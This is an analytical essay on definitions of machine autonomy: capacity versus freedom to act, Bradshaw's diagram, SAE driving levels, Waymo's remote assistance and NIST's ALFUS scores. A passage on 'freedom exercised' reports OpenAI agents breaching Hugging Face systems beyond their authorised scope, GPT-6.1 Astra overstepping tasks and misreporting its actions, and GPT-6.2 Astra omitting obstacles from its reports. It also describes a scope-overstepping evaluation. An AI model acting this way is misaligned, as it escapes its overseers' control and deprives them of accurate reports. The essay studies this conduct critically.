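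Varela held that nothing can be partly autopoietic. Froese and colleagues mention alternatives that allow for degrees. One is Mark Bickhard's proposal that autonomy is the degree to which a system actively contributes to its own persistence. By this measure, a rover that runs heaters to keep its electronics from freezing would have a little autonomy. Another is a series of steps from negative feedback, through the ability to hold one's internal state steady, to autopoiesis. A thermostat, which uses negative feedback, would be on the lowest step. Froese and colleagues admit that researchers would have to define these steps more precisely before they could measure anything with them.

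They class goal generation as a behavioural criterion, and they regard words like "goal" and "agenda" in such definitions as "rather loose metaphors". This gives the biological account a good answer to the example of the thermostat with a motivation called "cold". If the room stays cold, the people in it are worse off but the thermostat is not. A cell that fails to feed itself ceases to exist, so feeding matters to the cell however anyone describes it. The account's drawback is that it excludes almost everything that engineers call autonomous.

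### The 2013 reading of Luck and colleagues

Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish *self-sufficiency*, the capacity to do without help, from *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control. They mention the goal-generation account when drawing this distinction, and then claim that Luck and colleagues' absolute definition reflects a belief "in autonomy as self-sufficiency".

Luck and colleagues' view of autonomy seems closer to self-directedness than to self-sufficiency. They contrast it with a view on which autonomy is the degree to which an agent can achieve its goals without intervention. In their example, Michael is not self-sufficient at writing his paper, yet they count him as autonomous. They also derive autonomy from self-government, and remark that on their strong view autonomy by definition cannot be controlled from outside.

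But goal generation isn't quite self-directedness either. If an operator blocked everything a robot set out to do, the robot would still generate goals but have no freedom to pursue them. If an operator instead told a drone to search a valley and let it choose how, the drone would have plenty of freedom, but the goal would have come from the operator.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010), which shares two authors with the 2013 article, matches self-sufficiency and self-directedness with Castelfranchi's notions of independence and autonomy of delegation. It also lists other respects in which he thought an agent could be autonomous or dependent, including motivation, "goal dynamics" and "goal discretion". Goal generation fits these much better than it fits either of the two main senses.

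One could defend the 2013 reading by treating goals as something an agent needs, but this would make the account relative, while Bradshaw and colleagues present it as absolute. Johnson and colleagues quote Castelfranchi's view that any resource or power an agent needs to act defines a possible dimension of autonomy. On that view, an agent that makes its own goals would be self-sufficient with respect to goals.

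Treating goal generation as part of self-sufficiency is a mistake, but it does little harm to their claim that autonomy has more than one dimension, since a third dimension would support that claim. It matters more for their claim that no system is autonomous in general. Goal generation is the most direct challenge to that claim in their article, and the mistake lets them avoid answering it.

### What a machine is and how well it works

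These accounts seem to challenge the thesis that autonomy is relative to task and situation. "This agent generates its own goals" is a complete statement without mentioning a task, so it is a counterexample if the thesis covers every sense of "autonomous".

The two sides are more plausibly describing different properties, because a machine can have either one without the other. Suppose the riveting robot has its hunger and its urge to achieve, but needs a worker to guide it to every rivet. Luck and colleagues would call it autonomous, although it isn't autonomous from the worker for riveting. They wouldn't call an ordinary thermostat autonomous, because it has no such motivations, although it controls the temperature without a person's help. Luck and colleagues seem to accept this division. They call independence "a very distinctly relative notion", recommend it as a practical approximation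 to autonomy, and conclude that the name matters little if the machine is robust and flexible enough.

The relativity thesis therefore holds for how well a machine does a piece of work, but not for everything people mean by autonomy. The interaction claim, that autonomy is a relation between machine, work and situation, must be limited in the same way, since whether a system regenerates its own parts is a fact about that system.

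Accounts that place autonomy in the machine itself still tend to depend on the situation. A robot might generate its own goals about its battery but take every destination from its user, so someone who calls it autonomous still has to say which goals they mean. Boden reserves the greatest autonomy for behaviour that is, among other things, "nicely responsive to the specific problem-situation", which nobody can judge without knowing the situation.

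Boden's human examples raise the same difficulty. They come from Studs Terkel's interviews with American workers, including a spot welder who said "I'm a machine". Boden concludes that inhuman working conditions had compromised these workers' autonomy. But the welder presumably had the same capacity for reflection at home as at work, so the factory reduced only his chance to use it. The constitutive account handles this difficulty best. A cell also needs suitable surroundings, but in the wrong ones it dies, and there is no longer a cell whose autonomy could be in question.

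The inner accounts also capture what a machine does when nobody has given it a task. A statement of the form "M is autonomous from Y for task T" leaves this out, because it assumes someone has already named the task. Imagine two language-model agents that succeed equally often at every task on a long list. When the list runs out, one stops and the other finds something else to do. Their results on the listed tasks would not reveal this difference, but it would matter to anyone deciding whether to leave one of them running overnight.

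## Capacity to act alone and freedom to act

Before leaving a machine to work overnight, a person needs to know whether it can do the work without help and how much it will be free to do while nobody is watching. Bradshaw and colleagues call the first *self-sufficiency* and the second *self-directedness*, or freedom from outside control.

The capacity to act alone and the freedom to act do not entail each other. A surgeon who has just moved abroad may be able to remove an appendix, but no hospital will let her until she has a local licence. A fourteen-year-old whose parents are away is free to cook whatever he likes, even if he can't cook. Among machines, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) contrasts the Roomba, a robot that can vacuum a room without assistance, with a Mars rover that NASA's engineers controlled tightly.

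Johnson and colleagues also show that the same machine can receive opposite ratings. In their example, adapted from level six of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, a person asks the computer for options, asks it to select one and approves the choice. The computer generates the options, selects one, starts the action and reports on it if asked. Because the computer does all the work on the task, one could call it fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency. But because it acts only at the person's direction, they say it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness. That seems a little harsh, since a machine that proposes an action and waits for approval has more freedom than one that is told exactly what to do. Either way, the rating "level six" would not distinguish the computer's ability from its freedom.

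### The diagram of 2013

Bradshaw and colleagues use the two qualities as the axes of a diagram and mark each corner with the problem that designers meet there.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine acts freely in a situation beyond its abilities | Not well understood: the machine works well alone, but people cannot follow what it is doing |
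| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: a person has to direct most of the work | Under-reliance: the machine could do the work, but people hold it back |

A machine that can do little on its own and is free to do little is a burden on its operator. It may still be worth having, like an underwater arm whose every joint a pilot has to steer from the surface. But steering it takes the pilot's whole attention, and relieving people of this work is one of the main reasons for building more capable machines. Giving the arm more freedom would not help, because it would still be unable to do the job on its own.

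NASA's early Mars rovers are an example of under-reliance. NASA did not fully trust their more advanced abilities, and a failure would have been very costly, so a large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail and left some of those abilities partly unused.

"Under-reliance" suggests a mistake, but it can be sensible to hold back a capable machine when failure is expensive. Suppose that a machine succeeds at a task with probability p, that a failure costs L, and that a supervisor who costs c would prevent the failure. Leaving the machine alone is cheaper on average only if

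(1 − p)L < c

If a machine succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a failure costs £1,000, the average loss is £10 per run, so paying a supervisor £50 per run would be wasteful. If a failure costs £1 million, the machine is just as able, but the average loss is £10,000 per run and the supervisor is well worth £50.

This complicates the advice Bradshaw and colleagues draw from the diagram, which is to move up its diagonal at 45 degrees so that freedom and ability grow in balance. Neither axis has units, so the angle can't mean much. They do add that the balance has to suit the demands of the situation. Judging by the figures above, those demands include how bad a failure would be as well as how difficult the work is.

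Over-trust is the opposite error. For example, a gardener might leave a robot mower unattended on a lawn with a pond that it cannot detect. He could buy a better mower, switch this one off when he goes indoors, or put a fence around the pond. But people sometimes let a machine attempt more than it can do without trusting it. Engineers on a test range may let a robot walk until it falls over to find out where it fails.

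A machine has a place in this diagram only relative to a task. Johnson and colleagues mention driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, that could follow a road but not deal with traffic. If their engineers had let them drive freely, these cars would have been free and able on an empty road, but free and unable at a busy junction.

Bradshaw and colleagues think a new problem arises when a machine is both highly able to act alone and free to do so. The engineer David Woods calls it "strong silent automation". The machine gives the people around it too few signals to predict what it will do or to redirect it. They may be unable to find out what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Balancing ability and freedom better would not solve this, because both are already high.

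### A team experiment with simulated blocks

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested whether a more autonomous partner could make a team perform worse. They recruited 24 students at Delft University of Technology for a computer game in which a person and a software agent collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The players cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room it is in.

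Every student played once under each of four conditions:

1. The student directed each elementary action of the agent, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block.
2. One command covered several of these actions, for example going to a room and entering it.
3. The student could tell the agent to find a colour or deliver it, and the agent chose which rooms to search.
4. The student told the agent to achieve the goal, and the agent decided everything else, including whether to look for a block or deliver one.

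Johnson and colleagues ranked the conditions using Sheridan and Verplank's levels and *neglect tolerance*, which is based on how long a person can ignore a robot before it becomes unproductive. Neglect tolerance was infinite in the fourth condition because the agent could finish the whole job by itself.

The agent never made a mistake, so nobody could trust it too much. In each condition it accepted only the highest-level commands available, which prevented people from underusing it by steering it step by step when it could do more. The remaining problems were burden and *opacity*, the difficulty of knowing what the agent was doing. The agent reported when it had completed an assignment and gave no other information. Johnson and colleagues predicted that burden would fall and opacity would rise from the first condition to the fourth, and that the team's performance would therefore improve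 up to a point and then decline.

The predictions about burden and opacity were correct. The students ranked the conditions by how demanding the agent was and by how aware they felt of its current and future actions. A standard test for ranked data gave 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness, where anything above 7.8 was statistically significant. The students also gave fewer commands as autonomy increased.

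The evidence on performance is weaker. Average completion times improved and then worsened, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while errors such as redundant work added only about 30. Johnson and colleagues point out that the fourth condition was not the fastest for 83 per cent of the students, but this would be true of about 75 per cent even if the conditions made no difference. The gap is between the 20 students observed and the 18 expected by chance, and chance alone would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

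The errors fit the prediction better. The agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often in the fourth condition than in any other. Players lost ten blocks, five of them in the fourth condition and three in the first, but that is too few to conclude much. The two players also wasted time holding blocks of the same colour, almost always in the fourth condition. This was partly a result of the design, because the agent could choose its own block only in that condition.

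The students liked the third condition best. When asked which team had performed best, 63 per cent chose the third and 17 per cent chose the fourth. One reason they gave was "automatic, but still have control". Another was that the agent was "cleverest" in the third condition, although it could do more by itself in the fourth.

The game was simple, and Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out nearly all support for coordination. No condition combined the highest autonomy with useful reports from the agent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of autonomy from that of a lack of useful reports. The conditions also varied both what the agent did unaided and what it was free to decide, without separating the two, so the experiment cannot show which made the agent harder to follow. It does support the narrower claim that people can find a flawless partner harder to work with when it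 makes more of the decisions and tells them very little.

Another experiment with the game, described by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues in *RT4T*, suggests what the agent's partners were missing. People played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 per cent of their communication typically consisted of exchanges that were not needed to finish the task, such as news of where the blocks were and how the work was going. The lack of such news also hampered the silent agent, which had to choose rooms without knowing which ones the student had already searched.

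### Sets of actions

The 2013 diagram simplifies a scheme that Bradshaw and several colleagues published in 2004 in *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. Adjustable autonomy means varying a machine's independence as the work goes on. The 2004 scheme compares sets of actions, such as the possible, the permitted and the obligatory. According to Johnson and colleagues, Bradshaw calls self-sufficiency the descriptive dimension of autonomy and self-directedness the prescriptive one. The descriptive dimension covers what a machine can do, and the prescriptive dimension covers what rules allow or require it to do.

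The table below covers actions for the language-model agent that repairs a web shop. An action is *possible* if anyone could carry it out in the present situation. The agent is *able* to perform an action if it would succeed reliably and without help. The shop's owner decides which actions are *permitted* and which are *obligatory*.

| Action | Possible | Able | Permitted | Obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
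| Read the error log | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repair a test copy of the shop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish the repair on the live site | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Refund customers who paid twice | Yes | No, it often gets the amount wrong | Yes | No |
| Tell the owner what it changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent's permissions do not match its abilities. It is able to publish the repair but is not permitted to, so the owner is relying on it too little for that action. The owner is relying on it too much for refunds, which it is permitted to issue but cannot issue reliably.

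This is easy to miss in the diagram. A and P each contain four actions, so placing the whole agent by counting actions would put it on the diagonal, where ability and freedom are in balance. The diagram works for one action at a time, but an agent with many actions requires comparing the sets themselves.

If the owner allows the agent to publish repairs, the agent gains freedom without becoming more capable. If its developers train the model to read order records correctly, refunds enter A and the over-trust disappears, even though the owner hasn't changed any rules. If the shop's payment processor breaks down one afternoon, nobody, including the agent, can issue refunds, even though the model and its permissions are the same as they were that morning.

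The diagram cannot show obligations. Two agents may have the same abilities and permissions, while only one has to report every change it makes. This duty restricts that agent a little, but it also makes its actions easier to follow. An obligation is workable only if the required action lies in both A and P. If an owner requires the agent to keep the shop online but forbids it to restart the server when the server stops, the agent may be unable to obey both orders.

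### Are two dimensions enough?

Bradshaw and colleagues recommend "at least" two dimensions, leaving room for more. Goodrich and colleagues find that many definitions of autonomy follow the same pattern, pairing a robot's capability with its relationship to a human partner.

Castelfranchi lists many more ways in which an agent can be autonomous, and Johnson and colleagues give eleven of them. Information, interpretation, know-how, reasoning, planning, monitoring and skill all seem to be parts of self-sufficiency, since an agent that lacks one of them needs somebody to supply it. Discretion over plans and goals belongs with self-directedness. Motivation and "goal dynamics", like goal generation, don't fit either dimension very well. The two dimensions therefore summarize most of the list fairly well, but a designer who wants to know why an agent needs help has to look at the separate items.

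Johnson and colleagues have a different complaint, that both dimensions describe an agent by itself and not how well it works with others. They borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark. A pianist may play the same piece alone or in a duet, but the duet also requires her to adjust to someone else. Likewise, a person can help a robot find its way only if its navigation program accepts guidance. In the blocks game, the agent in the fourth condition had all the ability and freedom the task required, but more of either would not have made it a better partner, because it could neither tell the student which colour it was fetching nor use what the student had seen.

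### Permission usually follows ability

A sceptic might say that the two dimensions are one, because people give machines freedom once the machines have shown they can use it. Johnson and colleagues describe the history of military drones this way. Engineers first worked on making drones self-sufficient at tasks such as stable flight and following waypoints. As the drones became more reliable, attention turned to what their operators were willing to let them do.

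The capacity to act alone and the freedom to act tend to increase together, but they are distinct. A developer can give a very capable agent little freedom, and two users can give the same agent different permissions. Similarly, getting a licence allows a surgeon to operate but doesn't make them more skilled.

Capacity to act alone and freedom to act are harder to separate in practice. The engineers who checked Claude's routes for Perseverance limited the model's freedom but also helped it, because they could correct a bad route before the rover drove it. A success rate for the checked routes would therefore overstate how well the model could have planned drives alone. A restriction can also make an agent look less capable than it is. An agent that may not install software will fail some repairs it could otherwise have completed, so those failures show a lack of self-sufficiency only under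 that rule.

Restricting a machine also deprives people of evidence about what it can do. If engineers never let a rover choose its own path, they learn little about how well it would choose, and they may keep restricting it after the reasons for doing so are gone. They can reduce this problem with simulations or with trials in which failure does little harm, provided that the trials resemble the real work.

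### Freedom granted and freedom exercised

"Freedom from outside control" can mean that people have agreed not to interfere, or that nobody is in fact controlling the machine. Bradshaw and colleagues mostly mean the first, since they discuss what people allow a machine to do and hold that only people decide how to delegate authority. The difference hardly matters for a thermostat, which can do very little, but an AI agent with many tools can do a great deal that nobody authorised. An agent's *scope* is the set of actions and targets that people have authorised.

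In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents went far beyond the freedom to act that the company had given them in a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the agents as trying to complete their assignment, so they did not need goals of their own to exceed what people had allowed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the intrusion a week after it happened.

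In the 2013 diagram, "over-trust" means giving a machine freedom that exceeds its abilities. The term does not describe this case well, because these agents were able to do what they did and nobody had given them permission. OpenAI does seem to have trusted its barriers too much, but that is a different mistake from misjudging what the agents could do.

The sets of actions can represent the difference if we add E, the set of actions the agent carries out. E ∖ P then contains every action it carries out without permission. If the web-shop agent publishes its repair before the owner has allowed it to, the repair may work and count as a success in self-sufficiency, but the agent has still exceeded its scope.

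According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, partly because the model tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation.

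Digital Trends reports that the same model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is presumably difficult in part because obstacles differ in kind. A missing file and a locked account can both halt a repair, but somebody may have locked the account on purpose. An agent that treats both as technical problems will try to get past both, although its user wants that only for the missing file.

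OpenAI's other results do not support the conclusion that more capable agents are bound to overstep more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers more capable, never did so in the test. In October the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it scored 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a benchmark of professional tasks and was also more likely to stay within scope.

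Capability rose in all three newer models, while their tendency to overstep fell in two and rose in one. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and a model that scores zero on one test may still overstep elsewhere. A good result also may not carry over to the next version, since GPT-6.1 Astra came after the model that scored zero. Still, the results suggest that developers have to measure exercised freedom separately, because they cannot infer it from how well a model does its work.

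How well people can follow what an agent is doing also seems to vary separately. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's report that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most evaluations of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. An agent like this might stay within its scope and still give its user a false idea of how the job went.

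Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had paused training of its most capable models in September, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Disconnecting the models is meant to change what they can do, whereas a rule against contacting outside systems would have changed only what they were permitted to do. Disconnection does not depend on a model following a rule, though the July incident showed that barriers can fail too. It also makes a model less self-sufficient, because the model can't look up the manual for a program it has never seen.

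## Operating conditions and the case of automated driving

The car industry has a standard vocabulary for stating what a machine can do alone and in which conditions. It comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the current edition with ISO, the international standards body. J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where a person never has to drive.

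### A level for each feature

The levels divide up the *dynamic driving task*, everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, noticing and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Deciding where and when to travel is not part of it, so a driverless taxi can do the whole driving task even though its passenger chooses the destination. The levels also depend on who handles the *fallback*, the response when something breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions its makers planned for. Either a person takes over, or the car must reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely.

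| Level | What the feature does | What the person does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives | Not applicable |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Limited |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Limited |
| 3 | Does all the driving | Takes over on request | Limited |
| 4 | Does all the driving and the fallback | Nothing | Limited |
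| 5 | Does all the driving and the fallback | Nothing | Unlimited |

A level applies to a driving feature, such as automated parking, and only while that feature is engaged. One car can therefore pass through most of the levels in a single trip. Suppose a woman drives home from work. She leaves the office car park with every driving feature switched off (Level 0). On the main road she turns on adaptive cruise control, which keeps her distance from the car in front while she steers (Level 1). On the freeway another feature takes over the steering as well, and she watches the road (Level 2). In a traffic jam, a third feature does all the driving. She can stop watching the road, but she has to take over when the feature alerts her (Level 3). After the jam she drives the last few streets herself, gets out and sends the car to park itself (Level 4).

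SAE International describes a car with exactly these features, and it advises against the term "autonomous vehicle" partly because such a car has no single level of automation. In a robotaxi that never has a driver, the feature and the car effectively have the same level.

A feature's level depends on the role the manufacturer intends for the person, even if she neglects it. If she falls asleep in a traffic jam, the feature is still Level 3, and she is still supposed to take over.

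### The operational design domain

Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 also has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle works only on a single military base, in daylight and at up to 25 mph. Another feature works only on well-maintained freeways with clear lane markings, in slow traffic and fair weather. All the conditions have to hold at once, so the vehicle on the base is outside its domain after dark even if the roads are empty.

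Features at Levels 3 and 4 monitor these limits themselves, and nobody can engage the features outside them. A feature may remain within its domain on a short stretch of worn lane markings if it can continue driving, for example by following the car in front. A longer stretch may force it to hand control to the driver.

A level of driving automation tells readers little unless they also know the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Airport shuttles that run on a closed course, sheltered from the weather, have existed for decades and count as Level 4. So does a driverless taxi service that crosses a city among cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans. SAE International points out that a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much more demanding than such a shuttle. It therefore denies that the levels are a ranking, although the numbering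 makes them easy to read as one, and some authors have since modelled scales for AI agents on them.

The levels combine two separate matters, who does the driving and in what conditions, into one list. SAE International did this for simplicity and compensates by requiring that an accurate description of a feature between Levels 1 and 4 include both the level and the domain. This requirement is very nearly the thesis that autonomy is relative to task and situation, except that speakers can leave out the task because it is always some part of driving on a road.

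A level and a domain together specify everything in the statement "M is autonomous from Y for task T, in conditions C, at success rate p" except the success rate. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns one according to what it designed the feature to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 is classed as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and sometimes has to take the wheel. Two Level 4 taxis with the same domain could therefore differ greatly in how often they get stuck.

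Manufacturers sometimes restrict a feature's domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue or risk management, rather than because the feature lacks the ability to operate elsewhere. Someone who learns that an automated taxi stays off freeways therefore cannot tell whether it is unable to drive on them (a lack of self-sufficiency) or its owner does not let it (a lack of self-directedness).

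In November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped using many roads even though its cars' driving ability had not changed. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California regulators banned the cars from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended driving on interstates nationwide. Two days later, it recalled the cars for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand. The ban and the suspension limited where the cars could go, while the update was meant to improve what they could do.

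### Level 5

The domain at Level 5 is called unlimited, but it still has limits, so saying that a Level 5 car drives itself still assumes certain conditions. Level 5 is therefore not the counterexample to the relativity thesis that it may appear to be. A Level 5 feature has to cope with the roads and conditions, within its region of the world, in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. It may pull over and wait during a white-out snowstorm or when the road floods. A car that stays inside the United States for purely legal or business reasons can also count as Level 5.

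The definition of Level 5 therefore includes a task and a set of conditions, but it defines the conditions by reference to human drivers instead of listing them. "This car is at Level 5" is complete in the same way as "sugar is soluble", because the listener can supply the unstated conditions. A car that could not cross a Martian crater could still be at Level 5.

The human standard varies from place to place. In the Irish Times' *We are being sold a fantasy about autonomous vehicles*, Steve Chien, who develops AI for space probes at JPL, says that when he moved to Los Angeles from the Midwest, where it rains all the time, he thought Californians did not know how to drive in the rain. A car that matched the typical driver in Los Angeles might fall short of the typical driver in Chicago, so even a Level 5 rating is incomplete unless one knows the region.

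Level 5 is a coherent idea, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish that a car had reached it. SAE International would not automatically demote a Level 5 feature for meeting a road it could not handle, and does not specify how many such roads would disqualify it. This is reasonable as a description of what engineers are aiming for, but a passenger who wants to know whether the car will get her home needs evidence about the roads on her route.

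### What driverless taxis rely on

By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and the cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. In some of these they need human help. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a second-hand account in Italian, says the company has about 70 remote assistants, divided between the United States and the Philippines. They send suggestions to the driving software but do not control the car directly. Other robotaxi operators also use remote staff to varying degrees, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

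SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote driver steers or brakes in real time, which does not count as driving automation. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the car encounters a situation it cannot manage. In one example, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

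Under the official definition, the car in this example has done the complete driving task. That is debatable, because the same document includes recognising and classifying objects in the driving task, and a person recognised the bag. The best defence of this conclusion is probably that the car had already dealt with the object safely, by stopping, before anybody helped.

Remote assistants also make mistakes. According to Blasting News, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that a remote operator told a Waymo car to pass a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

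Other people help on the street. Jacobs, in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*, describes contractors who close doors that passengers have left ajar, because the car will not move until its sensor detects that they are latched. The job pays about $22 to $24, and towing a stranded car pays $60 to $80. Police or firefighters have also had to move stuck Waymo cars, on at least six occasions within several months according to Blasting News. In August 2025, a Waymo car could not get through slow traffic around a fire on a freeway in Redwood City, even with remote assistance. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about half an hour after the call.

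### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

These cars can usually handle a single dark traffic light. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat it as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm the choice. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power failures. This time nearly a third of the city lost power. The requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused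 the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

In an invented example, if 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours and each request takes two minutes, four people can just about cope. If each car needs help every ten minutes, the same work takes 200 people. With only four people, each car waits far longer because its situation includes all the other cars that need help, even though no car has become worse at crossing a junction.

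Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It does not say how many crossings a person confirmed or how many cars got stuck, so it is unclear how often a car managed alone. The company responded by sending its cars information about power failures so that they could act more decisively. This should make the cars rely less on remote assistants, though somewhat more on whoever supplies the information.

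The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, thinks such stops raise doubts about the car's automation level. He would classify a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote help. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he considers Level 3 arguably more appropriate. The current definition allows a stop in the car's own lane to count as a minimal risk condition, and Smith has spent four years pressing for a stricter minimum. On his view, a car's level depends partly on how bad a stop can be and still count as a fallback.

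Smith also suggests that a power failure could take down wireless communications, leaving the cars without any remote help when they most need it.

### Attachments

Tennant and Stilgoe (2021), in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, argue that this kind of dependence is normal for driverless cars. Between 2019 and 2021 they interviewed about 50 developers, researchers and others who worked on or had a stake in the technology. They borrow the word *attachments* from the sociologist Bruno Latour and use it to mean the relationships with people, objects, institutions and infrastructure that define a thing.

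The people Tennant and Stilgoe interviewed described many kinds of attachment between self-driving cars and the world around them. Most developers used maps that record fixed objects to the centimetre, and one developer's former employee explained that a car might stop dead if a windstorm had twisted a traffic light out of its expected position. Software that had learned from white lines could fail where something covered them. A mapping specialist mentioned a team of 100 people in India who labelled laser scans of streets. Tennant and Stilgoe conclude that the cars are less self-contained than their makers claim in public, and that people should ask where self-driving cars will work rather than when they will arrive.

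Developers handled these attachments in three ways. Some hoped to collect enough data to cope with every situation. Others began operating in one well-mapped place at a time. A third group wanted to simplify the surroundings, for instance by separating cyclists and pedestrians from the cars. One interviewee said that heavily constrained versions of the problem have existed for years in the form of monorails.

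In early 2021 Waymo's driverless service covered most roads within about 50 square miles near Phoenix, so its growth since then looks most like the second strategy. Attachments have evidently not stopped the technology from spreading, but they still affect where it spreads.

SAE International agrees with part of this argument. It avoids the word "autonomous" and calls a system that depends on communication or cooperation with outside entities "cooperative rather than autonomous".

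But none of this shows that the cars depend on a driver. Tennant and Stilgoe themselves point out that human motorists also rely on roads, fuel and traffic rules, and a man who drives himself to work is driving independently even though other people built the road. On Castelfranchi's account, a car can be autonomous from a driver while depending on a map-maker. For a blind passenger, independence from a driver may matter most, because it lets her travel without finding someone to take her.

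This reply works well for roads, signs and maps, because the people who supply them have usually finished their work before the trip begins. Remote assistants, however, help during the trip. Most passengers would probably not notice if the map-makers stopped work for a day, but some cars would soon be stuck if the remote assistants did. The cars therefore do not need a driver, but they still depend on the people who assist them remotely.

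The reply also does not settle who bears the burden of the attachments. Tennant and Stilgoe worry that cities will have to rebuild roads, and pedestrians will have to behave more predictably, to suit the cars. Some of the burden already falls on the public. Blasting News reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that first responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Smith regards the responders' work as in effect a subsidy to the companies that develop and operate the cars.

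## Measures that build in task and environment

SAE International's levels of driving automation come with a list of conditions but no measure of how difficult those conditions are. Roboticists, whose machines do many kinds of work besides driving, have tried to quantify how difficult the task and surroundings are and how little help the machine needs.

### Three scores for an unmanned vehicle

The most ambitious attempt began in 2003, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together government laboratories, military users and contractors. After seventeen workshops, the group published the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), credited to NIST's Hui-Min Huang, Elena Messina and James Albus. The group set out to define levels of autonomy but came to call its subject *contextual autonomous capability*.

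A washing machine illustrates why. It needs nobody during a wash cycle, so a measure of independence alone would rate it very highly. NIST therefore scores an unmanned system on three axes, typically from 0 to 10:

- *Mission complexity* depends on such things as how many subtasks the mission has, how many vehicles must cooperate and how much they have to plan as they go.
- *Environmental complexity* covers terrain, weather, obstacles, traffic and radio interference.
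- *Human independence* depends on how much of the time an operator intervenes, how much of the plan people wrote beforehand and how heavy the operator's workload is. A vehicle that occupies its operator for between 36 and 65 per cent of the time is near the middle of the scale.

To obtain the scores, an evaluator breaks the mission into subtasks, rates each of them on every relevant metric and averages the results upwards. NIST's example is a reconnaissance mission in which a vehicle has to move to a standoff position. This subtask scores 6 on one metric, which has a weight of 1, and 8 on another, which has a weight of 1.2:

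(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The sum is divided by the number of metrics. Dividing by the total weight of 2.2 instead would give 7.1. With these weights, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11, above the scale's maximum of 10. NIST lists as an open problem whether weights should add up to a fixed number, and it allowed only weights of zero and one until it had guidelines.

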